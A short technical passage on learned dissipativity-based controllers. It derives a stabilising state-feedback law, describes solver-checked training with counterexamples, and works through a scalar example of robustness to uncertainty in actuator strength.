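$$s = (u + R^{-1}S^\top x)^\top R\,(u + R^{-1}S^\top x) - x^\top(SR^{-1}S^\top - Q)x.$$

The controller $u = -R^{-1}S^\top x$ makes the first term zero. If the matrix in the second term is positive definite, $V$ decreases and the loop is stable. An automated logic solver checks the conditions and feeds any counterexample back into training. A reformulation removes $u$ from the dissipativity condition, so training needs only samples of the state.

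The argument uses the plant's equations only through the inequality for $\dot V$, so the controller stabilises every plant that satisfies the same inequality. For example, suppose the plant is $\dot x = ax + bu$, with $V = x^2/2$, $Q = 3$, $S = 1$ and $R = 0.25$. The controller is $u = -4x$, and the inequality holds whenever $(2 - b)^2 \le 3 - a$. If the designer assumed $a = b = 1$ and $a$ is correct, the guarantee covers actuators from about 0.59 to 3.41 times the assumed strength.

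The controller also minimizes an objective accumulated over an infinite time horizon. But that objective includes the learned functions, so training has to move it towards the one the designer wants.
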